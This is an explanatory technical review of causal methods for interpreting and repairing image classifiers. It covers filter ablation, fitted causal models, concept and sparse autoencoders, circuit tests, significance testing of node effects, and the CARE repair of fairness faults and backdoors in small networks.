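- The retrained effect is the loss that remains after the other weights have adapted to the filter's absence.
- The fitted effect is the loss that the regression equations predict.

The fitted effect estimates the frozen effect. The regressions use only data from a network with fixed weights, so the equations contain no information about how the weights would change during retraining. The computation this method requires should therefore be compared with the computation required to measure the frozen effect directly.

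That amount of computation is manageable. Testing each of VGG19's 5,504 filters on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images takes about 55 million forward passes. Kousar and Zia's smallest model classifies 50,000 images in about two minutes on one T4 graphics processor. At that speed, 55 million passes take about 37 hours. That speed was measured on images with 49 times as many pixels as CIFAR-10's. The experimenter can also save time by computing the layers before the ablated filter only once per image.

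Two years earlier, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, had already removed each of the 4,224 feature maps of VGG-16 in turn, without retraining, and recorded the change in the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. They thought that repeating this throughout the shrinking of a network would take too much computation, so they looked for faster estimates and compared each one with the measured ranking. One estimate multiplies each entry of a feature map by the derivative of the loss with respect to that entry, and averages the products over the map. A single backward pass per image provides the derivatives for all filters. For VGG-16 on photographs of birds, this estimate had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the measured effects within layers, compared with 0.27 for the size of a filter's weights. A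 correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

The fitted model is another low-compute estimate of the same kind, but Narendra and colleagues report no such correlation for it. They could have calculated one, since they were already zeroing filters in the network to produce training data for the regressions.

The retrained effect can be very different from the frozen one, because a filter can be important to a network as it stands and still be easy to replace. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) zeroed 25% of the filters in one layer of a VGG-19 trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They counted a prediction as accurate if the correct class was among the network's five highest scores. Immediately after the ablation, accuracy varied by up to 30 percentage points between copies of the network with different filters removed.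 After one pass through the training data, the copies had recovered to within one point of the original accuracy. When Meyes and colleagues alternated ablation and retraining until about 80% of the layer's filters were gone, the final accuracy was less than four points below the original.

Even retraining is now fast on CIFAR-10. The small network in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) could be trained 5,504 times in about five hours. VGG19 would take longer, and random differences between training runs would probably hide the effect of a single filter unless each run were repeated many times.

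### Inspection and joint interventions

A fitted model still has advantages over a table of measured effects. Each equation has one coefficient for each parent, so a reader can see which earlier filters contribute most to the prediction of a later one. If the equations are linear all the way to the class scores, as Narendra and colleagues describe them, switching off filter n changes the score of class k by

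Δsₖ = −cₖₙ rₙ,

where rₙ is the filter's norm and cₖₙ combines the coefficients along all the paths from the filter to the score. For a layer with 512 filters and ten classes, 5,120 such numbers give the effect of every possible ablation within the layer.

Switching filters off in the fitted model is most useful for testing combinations of filters. VGG19 has about 15 million pairs of filters, and testing them all on 10,000 images in the network itself would take about 150 billion forward passes. Larger groups have far too many combinations for any computer to test this way, but testing each combination in the fitted model takes only a few additions.

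In a linear model, switching off two filters always changes a score by the sum of their separate effects. The model therefore cannot represent a filter whose effect on the score changes when another filter is off, for example because a later layer compensates for the loss of either one. Accuracy can still fall by more than the sum of the separate losses. In the four-image example, switching off both filters loses all four right answers, although the separate losses add up to three.

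Such interactions seem to be large in some networks. When Kousar and Zia removed all the blocks of one type from a MambaVision model, accuracy fell by 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the losses from removing each block separately. Control disturbances of the same size and alignment gave a ratio of only 1.4 to 2.5, so the threshold between right and wrong answers does not explain all of the excess.

The best evidence that a fitted model can predict joint ablations comes from Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*. Their method, COAR, switches off a random subset of filters in the real network and records the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. After many such runs on an image z, it fits the equation

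margin(z) ≈ b + w₁o₁ + … + w_N o_N,

where oⱼ is 1 if filter j is on and 0 if it is off. Shah and colleagues then tested the equation on new random subsets. For a ResNet-18 with 2,306 filters, trained on CIFAR-10, the predicted and actual margins had an average correlation of 0.74 when 10% of the filters were off. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with 5% of its filters off, the correlation was 0.65. Adding up the measured effects of single ablations reached only 0.34. A fitted model can therefore predict joint ablations better than direct measurements made one filter at a time.

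COAR avoids two weaknesses of Narendra and colleagues' model. COAR's inputs are switches that the experimenter sets at random, so the content of the image cannot confound them. It also predicts the output in one step, so errors cannot accumulate through a chain of equations. However, fitting COAR takes a lot of computation. Shah and colleagues used 50,000 random subsets for the CIFAR-10 network, about 22 times as many runs per image as testing each filter once. The coefficient wⱼ reflects the average effect of filter j when about a tenth of the other filters are off, which may differ from its effect in the intact network.

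The fitted equations help researchers choose which combinations of filters to test. Shah and colleagues used them to select eight of the 22,720 filters in the ImageNet network. Switching these off reduced accuracy on the class "chain-link fence" from 66% to 20% while preserving overall accuracy. They confirmed the prediction by running the altered network, which takes much less computation than searching for the eight filters by trial and error.

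### Compression, transfer and hyperparameters

Narendra and colleagues suggest three uses for the fitted model, all intended to avoid retraining, and test none of them.

The most plausible use is compression, which makes a network smaller by removing filters. They propose using the model to predict the compressed network's accuracy. But it could at best predict the accuracy before retraining, and engineers usually retrain a compressed network because this recovers much of the loss. In one of Molchanov and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, five more passes through the training data raised a compressed VGG-16's top-5 accuracy from 77.8% to 84.5%, so even a perfect prediction of the accuracy before retraining would have been 6.7 points too low.

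A ranking could still help decide which filters to remove, but retraining reduces the benefit. *Recovering from Random Pruning* (2018) found that, after retraining, networks with randomly removed filters performed not much worse than networks pruned by standard criteria. *S4oP* (2026) similarly reports that in state-space models, a different kind of network, the number of channels removed from each layer matters more than which ones.

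The choice of which filters to remove still makes some difference, however. Molchanov and colleagues retrained briefly between removals and found that their derivative-based ranking beat random selection by 1 to 10 points on ImageNet for the same number of removed maps. Importance can also survive retraining. *Compact SO(3) Equivariant Atomistic Foundation Models via Structural Pruning* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.81 between the importance of the remaining channels before and after retraining in a compressed network for simulating atoms. A good ranking of filters may therefore be useful for compression, but the fitted model would have to be better than the derivative-based estimate, which requires no regressions.

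The second suggestion is to predict how well a network trained on one dataset would perform on a new task, without adapting it first. The equations describe activations on CIFAR-10 and their final outputs are its ten classes, so they have no output for a new class. Adapting the network would also change the weights that the equations summarise. Narendra and colleagues say their formulation largely assumes a fixed dataset.

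They also hope to predict accuracy under different hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training. One example is the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. The causal model has no variable for the learning rate, and training with a different rate would produce a network with different weights and therefore different equations. To predict that network's accuracy, researchers would need data from many networks trained with different settings, but the fitted model uses data from only one.

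## Learned concepts as variables in place of filters

Ranking filter 15 first does not show what filter 15 detects. Harradon and colleagues therefore did not use the network's own units as variables. Someone who wants to know whether a pedestrian's head mattered for the detection needs a variable for heads, which a model made of neurons does not have.

Harradon and colleagues also argue that individual activations have no special status. Suppose a layer outputs two numbers, a₁ and a₂. An engineer could insert a layer that computes a₁ + a₂ and a₁ − a₂, followed by another that converts these back. The network would make the same predictions, but it would now contain units that carry the same information in a different form. They conclude that researchers may choose whichever form people understand best. Filters do differ from other choices in one way, since the non-linear function acts on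 each filter's output separately, but they are only one possible choice of variables.

### Two requirements for a concept-level model

Let O be the network's outputs, X its inputs, R its neurons and C a set of concepts computed from the neurons. Harradon and colleagues want the two models to satisfy

∫ P(O, X, R) dR = ∫ P(O, X, C) dC

P(O, X | R, do(x′)) = P(O, X | C, do(x′)).

The first line requires both models to pair the same inputs with the same outputs once the internal variables are averaged out. The second requires them to agree after someone changes an input, for example by erasing the head from a photograph.

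Neither requirement covers interventions on the concepts themselves, which the method later measures. A model whose only concept is the network's final answer would satisfy both without explaining anything. Harradon and colleagues therefore need further criteria. There should be few concepts, each should respond to a connected area with a consistent visual pattern, and together they should keep all the information the classification needs.

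### Autoencoders at several depths

The concepts come from autoencoders, networks that learn to convert their input into a code and then reconstruct the input from it. Harradon and colleagues insert three or four autoencoders at even intervals among a classifier's convolutional layers. They train the shallowest first, insert it, and then train the next. The encoder c and the decoder d each have three convolutional layers, so the code is still a stack of grids, called coded feature images.

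Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses. For the activations a at the chosen layer, the shallow loss is the total absolute error of the reconstruction:

L_shallow = |d(c(a)) − a|₁

The deep loss compares predictions. If r stands for the rest of the network, it is

L_deep = KL(r(a) ‖ r(d(c(a)))),

where KL(p ‖ q) = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ) measures how far the class probabilities q are from p. If the original network gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.9 and the version with the autoencoder gives 0.8, the deep loss is about 0.04. At 0.5 it would be about 0.37.

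The interpretability loss rewards codes that are mostly zero, spatially smooth and independent of one another. The total is

L = λ_shallow L_shallow + λ_deep L_deep + λ_interp L_interp.

Harradon and colleagues make λ_deep much larger than λ_shallow, so the decoder can alter the activations as long as the prediction is preserved. This gives the autoencoder more freedom to find a readable code. They adjusted the weights by factors of ten until the output looked reasonable.

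A low deep loss shows that the unaltered code preserves predictions, but zeroing part of the code may not have the same effect as removing the corresponding information from the original network.

### A Bayesian network of concepts

Harradon and colleagues run many images through the classifier with the autoencoders in place. In each run, they set each coded feature image to zero with probability 0.1, independently of the others, and record the codes at later levels. They intervene on the code because they expect this to produce more realistic activations than changing the feature maps directly. They then discard coded feature images that hardly vary, average each remaining one to a single number, and sort that number into two bins.

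The resulting two-valued variables form a Bayesian network, a directed acyclic graph in which each variable has a table of probabilities given its parents' values. Multiplying the tables gives the joint distribution:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Πᵢ P(xᵢ | paᵢ)

Intervening on xᵢ deletes the factor for xᵢ and fixes its value. Each concept depends on all the concepts one level earlier, and the shallowest concepts depend on the image's class label.

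The published results for VGG16 on the Inria dataset of pedestrian photographs list 14 concepts, with at most four on any level. Each table therefore needs at most 2⁴ = 16 rows for its concept parents, whereas a model that gives each VGG19 filter two values needs 2²⁵⁶ rows. The tables can also represent a concept that matters only when another is absent, which linear equations cannot.

This simplification creates three problems. Sorting an average into two bins loses even more information than taking a filter norm, so the lost pattern can again act as a hidden common cause. The classifier never receives the class label, so the arrows from the label describe which photographs exist rather than how the classifier works. The graph also has no variable for the pixels, so it cannot answer the second requirement's question about changed inputs.

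### The expected causal effect

Harradon and colleagues compare an intervention with no intervention at all:

Effect(xᵢ → xⱼ, Z) = P(xⱼ | do(xᵢ), Z′) − P(xⱼ | Z′)

Z is whatever evidence is available about an image, and Z′ is the part of it that is not downstream of Xᵢ. The expected causal effect weights each value of Xᵢ by its probability given all the evidence:

E[Effect] = Σₓ P(Xᵢ = x | Z) · Effect(x → xⱼ, Z)

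Suppose a concept is on for half the images and nothing confounds it with the output. The probability of "pedestrian" is 0.9 after someone switches the concept on and 0.5 after someone switches it off, so it is 0.7 without intervention. The average causal effect is 0.4. On Harradon and colleagues' measure, switching on has an effect of +0.2 and switching off has an effect of −0.2. If the evidence is that the network answered "pedestrian", the concept was on with probability 0.45/0.70 ≈ 0.64, and the expected effect is

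0.64 × 0.2 + 0.36 × (−0.2) ≈ 0.06.

When there is no evidence, the two terms cancel and the result is zero. The expected causal effect can therefore be far smaller than the change an intervention produces, and it does not measure a loss of accuracy.

Harradon and colleagues applied the method to VGG19 on bird photographs and to VGG16 and a six-layer network on the pedestrian data. They give a table of effects only for VGG16. The strongest concept at each level is:

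| Level | Expected causal effect |
|---|---|
| 4 (deepest) | 0.175 |
| 3 | 0.097 |
| 2 | 0.057 |
| 1 | 0.028 |
| 0 (shallowest) | 0.017 |

The steady decline may be partly an artefact of the Bayesian network, where an early concept can influence the output only through the two-valued variables in between, and each level can lose some of the concept's effect. Comparisons within a level are safer. At level 3, a concept that Harradon and colleagues interpret as a person's outline has an effect of 0.097, while one they interpret as feet has an effect of 0.0007. They infer that visible feet may matter little to the classifier.

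This inference depends on the names given to the concepts. To name a concept, Harradon and colleagues took a photograph, found the photographs with the most similar coded feature images, and looked for what they had in common. They did not name the top-ranked concept or erase the feet from photographs to check the other result.

Later work shows how this kind of naming can mislead. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, looked for the parts of an image that make a learned feature respond, and often found them away from where the response was highest. One feature that seemed to detect an open mouth also depended on eyes and a nose. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) proposes changing the feature and decoding the result into an image, so a person can see what the change adds or removes.

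The most important test missing from Harradon and colleagues' report is a check of the Bayesian network's predictions against the classifier. They could have held out some combinations of zeroed concepts, predicted the classifier's output for them, and compared the predictions with actual runs. They also do not give the classifier's accuracy with the autoencoders inserted. The effect of 0.175 therefore comes from a fitted model whose accuracy under intervention is unknown.

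### Sparse autoencoders in image classifiers

Most recent work of this kind uses sparse autoencoders, which have a simpler encoder and decoder but a much larger code. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* gives the standard form:

h = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec h + b_dec

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

Here x is a list of activations, x̂ is its reconstruction and h is the code, whose entries are called features. The code has more entries than x, but the second term of the loss keeps most of them at zero. The code is larger because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and the extra entries can give each of these its own feature. But no feature is guaranteed to match the concept a researcher wants to study.

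*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats these features as hypotheses for experiments to test. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, ran such a test on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network that identifies 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. The autoencoder turned each position's 768 activations in the last stage into 8,192 features and explained 99.78% of the variance. Sharma chose eight features that seemed to represent parts such as landing gear or fuselage windows, and used the 50 image patches that activated each one most. The table gives averages over the eight:

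| Intervention | Drop in correct class's score | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Zero the feature everywhere | 0.098 | 0% |
| Blur the area around the patch | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random area of the same size | 1.074 | 4.5% |

The baseline for zeroing was a run with the autoencoder in place and no feature removed, so reconstruction error does not explain the small effect. Zeroing even a feature whose top 50 patches all showed Boeing 747s reduced the correct class's score by only 0.237. Many features apparently share the evidence in the blurred area. A feature can therefore show the location of the evidence the classifier uses, even if removing that feature alone has little effect.

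Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, obtained a much larger effect. In a ResNet-18 trained on ten classes, suppressing one "church" feature brought accuracy on churches close to zero and hardly affected the other classes. Flovik trained the autoencoder on the pooled output just before the class scores, where one feature dominates each class. The intervention was also broader than zeroing a feature. It multiplied each weight in the final layer by

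max(0, 1 − α|cⱼ|),

where cⱼ is the feature's contribution to activation j and α is the strength of the edit. This weakens everything that passes through those activations, including the contributions of other features.

### A graph of features across all layers

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) presents the closest successor to Harradon and colleagues' model. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers, called a token, that every layer updates. The study trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of three such networks: a classifier called ViT; DINOv2, which learned without labels; and CLIP, which learned to match images with text. The nodes of its graph are autoencoder features averaged over the image, plus an error node in each layer for what the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

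The graph has no fitted probability tables. The importance of an arrow from feature u to a later feature d is an estimate based on the network's own derivatives:

I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d)(∂d/∂u)(u − u′),

where m is the class score and u′ is the feature's median over the dataset. Starting from the last layer, the method keeps the most important nodes and then works backwards, choosing the nodes that most affect those already selected. The selection is called a circuit.

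The study tested circuits by intervention on 1,500 ImageNet images. Faithfulness is the share of the class score that remains when every node outside the circuit is set to its median:

(m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(everything) − m(nothing))

A second test ablates the circuit's nodes in one layer and measures how far the activations of its later nodes fall. The scores average over circuits of many sizes:

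| | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, selected nodes | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |
| Faithfulness, random nodes | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Fall in later nodes, selected | 54.5% | 54.8% | 53.8% |
| Fall in later nodes, random | 35.6% | 33.9% | 31.1% |

This is much better evidence than Harradon and colleagues offered, because the interventions take place in the network. The second test shows that the selected nodes influence one another, but it does not compare the size of each fall with a prediction.

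In one example, ViT recognises a Granny Smith apple. Its circuit has features for green in the early layers, features for round shapes in layer 6, and a feature specific to Granny Smiths in layer 9. But the error node seems to contribute substantially between layers 8 and 9, where the Granny Smith feature forms. Part of the step from "green" and "round" to "Granny Smith" therefore depends on information that no feature represents.

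The features can still be useful for changing the network. ViT associates graffiti with freight cars because the two often appear together in ImageNet. In the study, ablating one such misleading feature for each of seven classes improved a score for telling real members of the class from images with only the misleading cue. The score rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect, while overall accuracy fell from 84.9% to 84.8%.

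### What the learned features fail to reproduce

The study accepted autoencoders that left up to 15% of the variance unexplained. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) measured how a similar gap affects predictions. They replaced the fully connected blocks in a CLIP network with sparse features that predict each block's output from the current and earlier layers. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, the features explained about 90% of the variance. Replacing the blocks in the last five of the twelve layers left accuracy unchanged at 80.4%, but replacing all twelve reduced it to 68.9%. Small errors accumulate because each replaced block receives the errors of the ones before it. With all twelve replaced, the network must disagree with the original on at least 11.5% of images.

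The share of variance explained can also overstate how well an autoencoder reproduces activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a single direction accounts for 96.2% of the variance in DINOv2's patch activations, so an autoencoder that reproduces this direction well can score highly even if it reproduces the others poorly. The unexplained share was only 1.3% overall but 34.3% outside that direction. Adding registers, which are extra tokens that belong to no patch, nearly removes this discrepancy, and the study of circuits used a version of DINOv2 that has them.

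A learned feature may reflect one training run of the autoencoder rather than the network itself, even when the reconstruction is good. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained five autoencoders on the same layer from different random starting points and paired each sampled feature with its closest match in the others. Li then ablated the two features separately and compared the resulting changes in the network's output. A pair passed if the difference between the changes was at most half the size of the first change. In three settings with DINOv2 and SigLIP, another network trained on images and text, between 12% and 70% of the 2,560 pairs passed. None passed when Li shuffled the matches. Many learned features therefore have no single counterpart with the same effect in another autoencoder, whereas a trained network's filters are the same for everyone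 who analyses it.

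## Measuring causal effects in the network itself

Methods based on fitted equations or learned concepts estimate effects through a second model, whose errors can distort the results. Two later methods still describe the network as a structural causal model, but they compute each effect by running the real network with one part changed. *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks* (Ahmad, Bereux and colleagues, 2023) cuts the connections that leave a filter. CARE sets single neurons to chosen values, ranks the neurons by their effects, and uses the ranking to repair the network.

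### Cutting the weights that leave a filter

Ahmad and colleagues use the word "node" for a filter in a convolutional layer and for a neuron in a dense layer. Dense layers usually come at the end of a classifier, and each of their neurons computes one number from all the outputs of the layer before. The weights wⱼ carry the output of node j into the next layer. For a filter, they are the slices of the next layer's filters that apply to its feature map. The treatment effect of changing them is

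TE = ŷ(wⱼ = u₁) − ŷ(wⱼ = u₀),

where ŷ is the class score for an image, u₀ is the original set of weights and u₁ = βu₀. Setting β to 0 cuts the connections, and a value between 0 and 1 weakens them. All other weights stay the same.

Cutting every weight that leaves a filter has the same effect as setting its feature map to zero. But Ahmad and colleagues usually cut only some of these weights, because their algorithm works backwards from a single class:

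1. Choose a class, such as the digit 3, and a set of images that belong to it.
2. For each node in the last hidden layer, cut its connection to the score for that class and record the treatment effect on every image.
3. Test whether the average effect differs from zero. A significantly negative effect makes the node "critical" for the class, and a significantly positive effect makes it "harmful".
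4. Move back one layer. For each node there, cut all its connections to the critical nodes at once, record the effects and test them in the same way.
5. Continue to the first layer.

The critical nodes and the connections between them form a graph for that class. For the digit 3, the graph of a small LeNet includes eight filters in the second convolutional layer.

The algorithm leaves other connections in place, so the effects it measures can differ from those of an ablation. Suppose a filter adds 3 to the class score through a critical node and subtracts 3 through a harmful one. Switching the filter off leaves the score unchanged, but the algorithm cuts only the connection to the critical node, measures an effect of −3 and classifies the filter as critical.

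The test in step 3 divides the average effect by its standard error:

t = mean(TE) / (s/√n),

where s is the standard deviation of the effect across images and n is the number of images. The 2023 preprint compares this ratio with a normal distribution (a z-test), on the grounds that the samples are large. In the version published at the computer-vision conference WACV, Ahmad and colleagues use a two-sided t-test, which allows for the extra uncertainty of small samples. Both versions use a 5% significance level, so with many images a node passes if t is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

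### Stability across 1,000 runs

Ahmad and colleagues checked whether the choice of β affects which nodes pass. They ran the procedure 1,000 times on each of four networks, with β ranging from about 0.01 to 0.5. Between 98% and 100% of the nodes that appeared in any run appeared in every run.

In the last hidden layer, this result follows from the arithmetic. If a node outputs a and has weight w to the class score, then

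TE = (β − 1)wa.

Changing β multiplies the effect on every image by the same factor. The mean and the standard deviation change in proportion, so t stays the same. Here is an example with three images, on which the node outputs 1, 2 and 3:

| Intervention | Effects | Mean | Standard deviation | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut a weight of 2 | −2, −4, −6 | −4 | 2 | −3.46 |
| Halve a weight of 2 | −1, −2, −3 | −2 | 1 | −3.46 |
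| Cut a weight of 0.002 | −0.002, −0.004, −0.006 | −0.004 | 0.002 | −3.46 |

In earlier layers, the non-linear functions break this exact proportionality, so the 1,000 runs do provide evidence there that the strength of the intervention matters little. They provide no evidence about the choice of images, because only β varied.

That choice can matter a great deal. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured the effects of connections in a small language model exactly and found that they varied widely between inputs. They then used the bootstrap, drawing 100 new datasets by sampling the original inputs with replacement, and repeated the search for important connections on each. The selected sets differed substantially. These results concern language models and faster, approximate effect estimates, so they may not carry over to Ahmad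 and colleagues' graphs. The same check would work there, by resampling the images of a class 100 times and counting how often each filter comes out as critical.

### Why a significant effect can be unimportant

A bigger problem is that the test doesn't measure the size of an effect. In the last row of the table above, a weight of 0.002 produces the same t as a weight of 2, although its effect on the score is a thousand times smaller. In a ResNet, the activations just before the class scores are never negative, so cutting a positive weight can only lower the score and cutting a negative weight can only raise it. With enough images, the test in that layer therefore only separates positive weights from negative ones, whatever their size.

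The number of images also determines which effects pass:

| Number of images | Smallest significant average effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0.41 |
| 500 | 0.088 |
| 50,000 | 0.0088 |

ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, and Ahmad and colleagues divided it into one part for finding the graph and another for testing it. An even split would leave 25 images of each class for finding the graph, few enough to miss a moderate effect. With 50,000 images, the opposite happens. An average effect of 0.01 standard deviations gives

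z = 0.01 × √50,000 ≈ 2.24,

which is significant. If the effects follow a bell curve, cutting this node's connections moves the score in the direction of the average on 50.4% of images and in the opposite direction on 49.6%.

Testing many filters produces false positives. If a layer had 512 filters and none had any average effect, about 5% of the tests, or 26, would come out significant. Around 13 filters would count as critical and 13 as harmful, and the algorithm would cut connections to those falsely counted as critical. But a working filter rarely has an average effect of exactly zero, since it feeds into the whole next layer. With large samples, the more common problem is therefore that a real but negligible effect tests as significant.

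Statisticians have several corrections for multiple tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false positives among the accepted results. As *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) explains in a study of groups of neurons, it sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

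pₖ ≤ kα/m,

and accepts the first k results. Suppose four filters have p-values of 0.001, 0.02, 0.045 and 0.2, and α is 0.05. Without correction, three filters pass. Benjamini–Hochberg accepts two, because 0.02 is below 2 × 0.05/4 = 0.025 but 0.045 is above 3 × 0.05/4 = 0.0375. Bonferroni accepts only the first. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee assumes that the tests are independent, which is doubtful for filters in one network measured on the same images. Bleher therefore had reason to compare several corrections when testing many links within networks, and chose Bonferroni, the strictest, after finding that the choice made little difference.

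A filter's effect can be statistically significant but unimportant, even after correction for multiple comparisons. For 512 filters, the Bonferroni correction raises the threshold for z from 1.96 to about 3.9, but with 50,000 images, an average effect of 0.018 standard deviations still passes.

Reporting the size of each effect with an interval is more informative. Asiaee gives a simple one for any score between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average over n randomly drawn tests lies within

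√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the true average. For the accuracy of a network with one filter switched off, 50,000 images and δ = 0.05 give a margin of 0.6 percentage points. Dividing δ by 512 widens the margin to 1.0 point but makes all 512 intervals valid together. With 25 images the margin for a single filter is 27 points. The formula holds only if the experimenter fixes n in advance. For experimenters who look at the results as they come in and stop when satisfied, Asiaee provides wider intervals that remain valid at every point.

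Comparing a component's effect with the effects of random components is more useful than testing whether it differs from zero. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) describes ablations of neuron sets associated with 16 constructs in a model trained on text tokens, each compared with 320 random sets of the same size. By the end of training, eight of the 16 sets increased the model's error more than every one of their random sets did, and all eight remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The number of random sets limits how small the p-value can be. With 320, the minimum is 1/321, just below the threshold of 0.05/16 at the strictest step of the correction. Testing 512 sets of filters to the same standard would require more than 10,000 random sets.

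### Masking the top-ranked nodes

Ahmad and colleagues' strongest evidence is how far accuracy fell when they switched off a small share of a network's nodes. They ranked the critical nodes in each layer by treatment effect, switched off the top ones in all layers together, and measured accuracy on separate test images of the same class. They did this for ten ImageNet classes in ResNet18, ResNet50V2, MobileNetV2 and ConvNeXt-Tiny. In all four networks, accuracy on the class fell drastically before they had switched off 20% of its critical nodes. Half the critical nodes made up at most 3.8% of a network's nodes on average.

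The top-ranked nodes are therefore necessary as a group, and the result holds on images not used in the ranking. But the published curves include no comparison with removing the same number of random nodes. Removing even a few nodes from every layer could do considerable damage, since errors accumulate across layers. The curves also show accuracy only on the class in question. If accuracy on the other classes fell just as far, the nodes would be necessary for classification in general rather than for that class in particular. Shah and colleagues avoided this ambiguity when they switched off eight filters for "chain-link fence" by also checking that overall accuracy was preserved.

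The proposed repair has a similar weakness. Ahmad and colleagues switch off harmful nodes, up to about 1% of them, and report that this improves predictions for a class without retraining. A node counts as harmful if removing it raises the class's score on images of that class. Removing such nodes makes the network choose the class more often, perhaps also for images of other classes. Accuracy on the one class doesn't measure those errors, since a network that answered "wolf" for every picture would classify all wolves correctly.

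Ahmad and colleagues also combine the responses of the critical nodes into heatmaps over the image and compare these with saliency maps. When they added noise to the image, their heatmaps changed less than any of the others. This may be partly because their method uses one fixed graph for all images of a class. When they covered image regions in the order given by each heatmap, their method did about as well as the best alternatives on ImageNet.

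### CARE: ranking neurons by misbehaviour

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*, rank neurons by their effect on a specific fault. In CARE (causality-based repair), y measures the misbehaviour, and the score of a neuron x is

E[y | do(x = β)],

the average misbehaviour over many inputs when the neuron outputs β regardless of the input. Here β is an activation value, whereas Ahmad and colleagues use the letter for a multiplier. The formula doesn't subtract the network's normal misbehaviour, but that number is the same for every neuron, so subtracting it would not change the ranking.

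The choice of β changes the ranking. Suppose neuron A makes the network misbehave whenever it is active, and neuron B has no influence. Average misbehaviour is 0.9 with A held on and 0.1 with A held off. It stays at 0.5 whatever happens to B. A therefore ranks above B if β means "on" but below B if β means "off", even though A is the cause. Choosing what value to give a component is also a general problem with ablation.

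CARE selects the 10% of neurons with the highest scores and adjusts their weights by particle swarm optimisation. This search method keeps 20 candidate sets of weights and repeatedly moves each towards the best set it has found so far and the best found by any candidate. The search minimises

(1 − α)U + α(1 − accuracy),

where U is the measured rate of misbehaviour and α sets the importance of accuracy.

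In Sun and colleagues' main example, a network with 139 neurons predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Its rate of favourable predictions differs by 1.30 percentage points between women and men, and the researchers set a deliberately strict limit of 1 point. For each neuron, y is the difference between the scores of two people who are identical except for gender. Ranking the neurons takes 12,400 samples and two minutes. CARE selects 13 neurons, and with α at 0.8 the search stops after 17 rounds. The gap falls to 0.70 points, within the limit, but accuracy also falls, from 0.88 to 0.86. The difference between 1,000 women and 1,000 men therefore shrinks by 6 favourable predictions, while the network makes about 20 more mistakes per 1,000 people.

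The results for backdoors are more impressive. A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker trains into a network, so that any image containing a certain trigger receives the attacker's chosen label. Here the trigger was a small white square in the corner. CARE had the following effect on three convolutional networks:

| Dataset | Attack success before | Attack success after | Change in accuracy |
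|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 98.1% | 0% | −0.03 points |
| Handwritten digits | 98.7% | under 1% | −0.4 points |
| Clothing | 99.8% | 0.07% | +0.6 points |

Sun and colleagues assumed that the defender does not know the trigger, so they used an existing technique to reconstruct it. They measured attack success with the reconstructed trigger, which differs visibly from the real one. They also scored the search's candidates on test images, so results may be somewhat worse on new images.

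Sun and colleagues applied CARE only to the dense layers in these experiments, because convolutional layers tend to detect local features such as edges and textures. The results show that editing the last few layers can block a backdoor, but they do not show whether CARE would find the right convolutional filters.

### Does causal selection beat other selection?

Sun and colleagues tested the ranking by running the same search on neurons they had chosen in other ways. Each percentage in the table is the average reduction in misbehaviour over six fairness tasks, three backdoors and three networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions but sometimes violate safety rules.

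| Selection | Fairness | Accuracy lost in fairness tasks | Backdoors | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal (CARE) | 61.9% | 1.5 points | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| By derivatives | 73.6% | 17.8 points | 27.4% | 35.7% |
| Random | 73.7% | 11.8 points | 6.4% | 24.4% |
| All weights | 67.8% | 20.1 points | 36.2% | 74.2% |

For backdoors and safety, causal selection clearly wins. For fairness, even random neurons reduced the bias more, but at a far greater cost in accuracy. (A network that gives everyone the same answer is perfectly fair by this measure, so a large fairness gain means little if accuracy collapses.)

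The comparison somewhat favours CARE. Sun and colleagues chose α separately for each network after seeing how CARE performed with different values, then used the same α for the other selections. They also gave the search over all weights only as much time as CARE needed, and it stopped before converging.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast with a different ranking method in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*. The method, SHARPEN, estimates each neuron's contribution and compares a backdoored network with a clean copy. Adjusting the top-ranked neurons of a VGG13 reduced the success of a backdoor by 99.1%, compared with 0.5% for the same number of random neurons and 0.05% for the lowest-ranked ones. On census data, adjusting random neurons still reduced racial bias by 36.4%, compared with 90.8% for the top-ranked ones. The choice of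 neurons therefore seems to matter much more for a backdoor than for a bias that many neurons may share.

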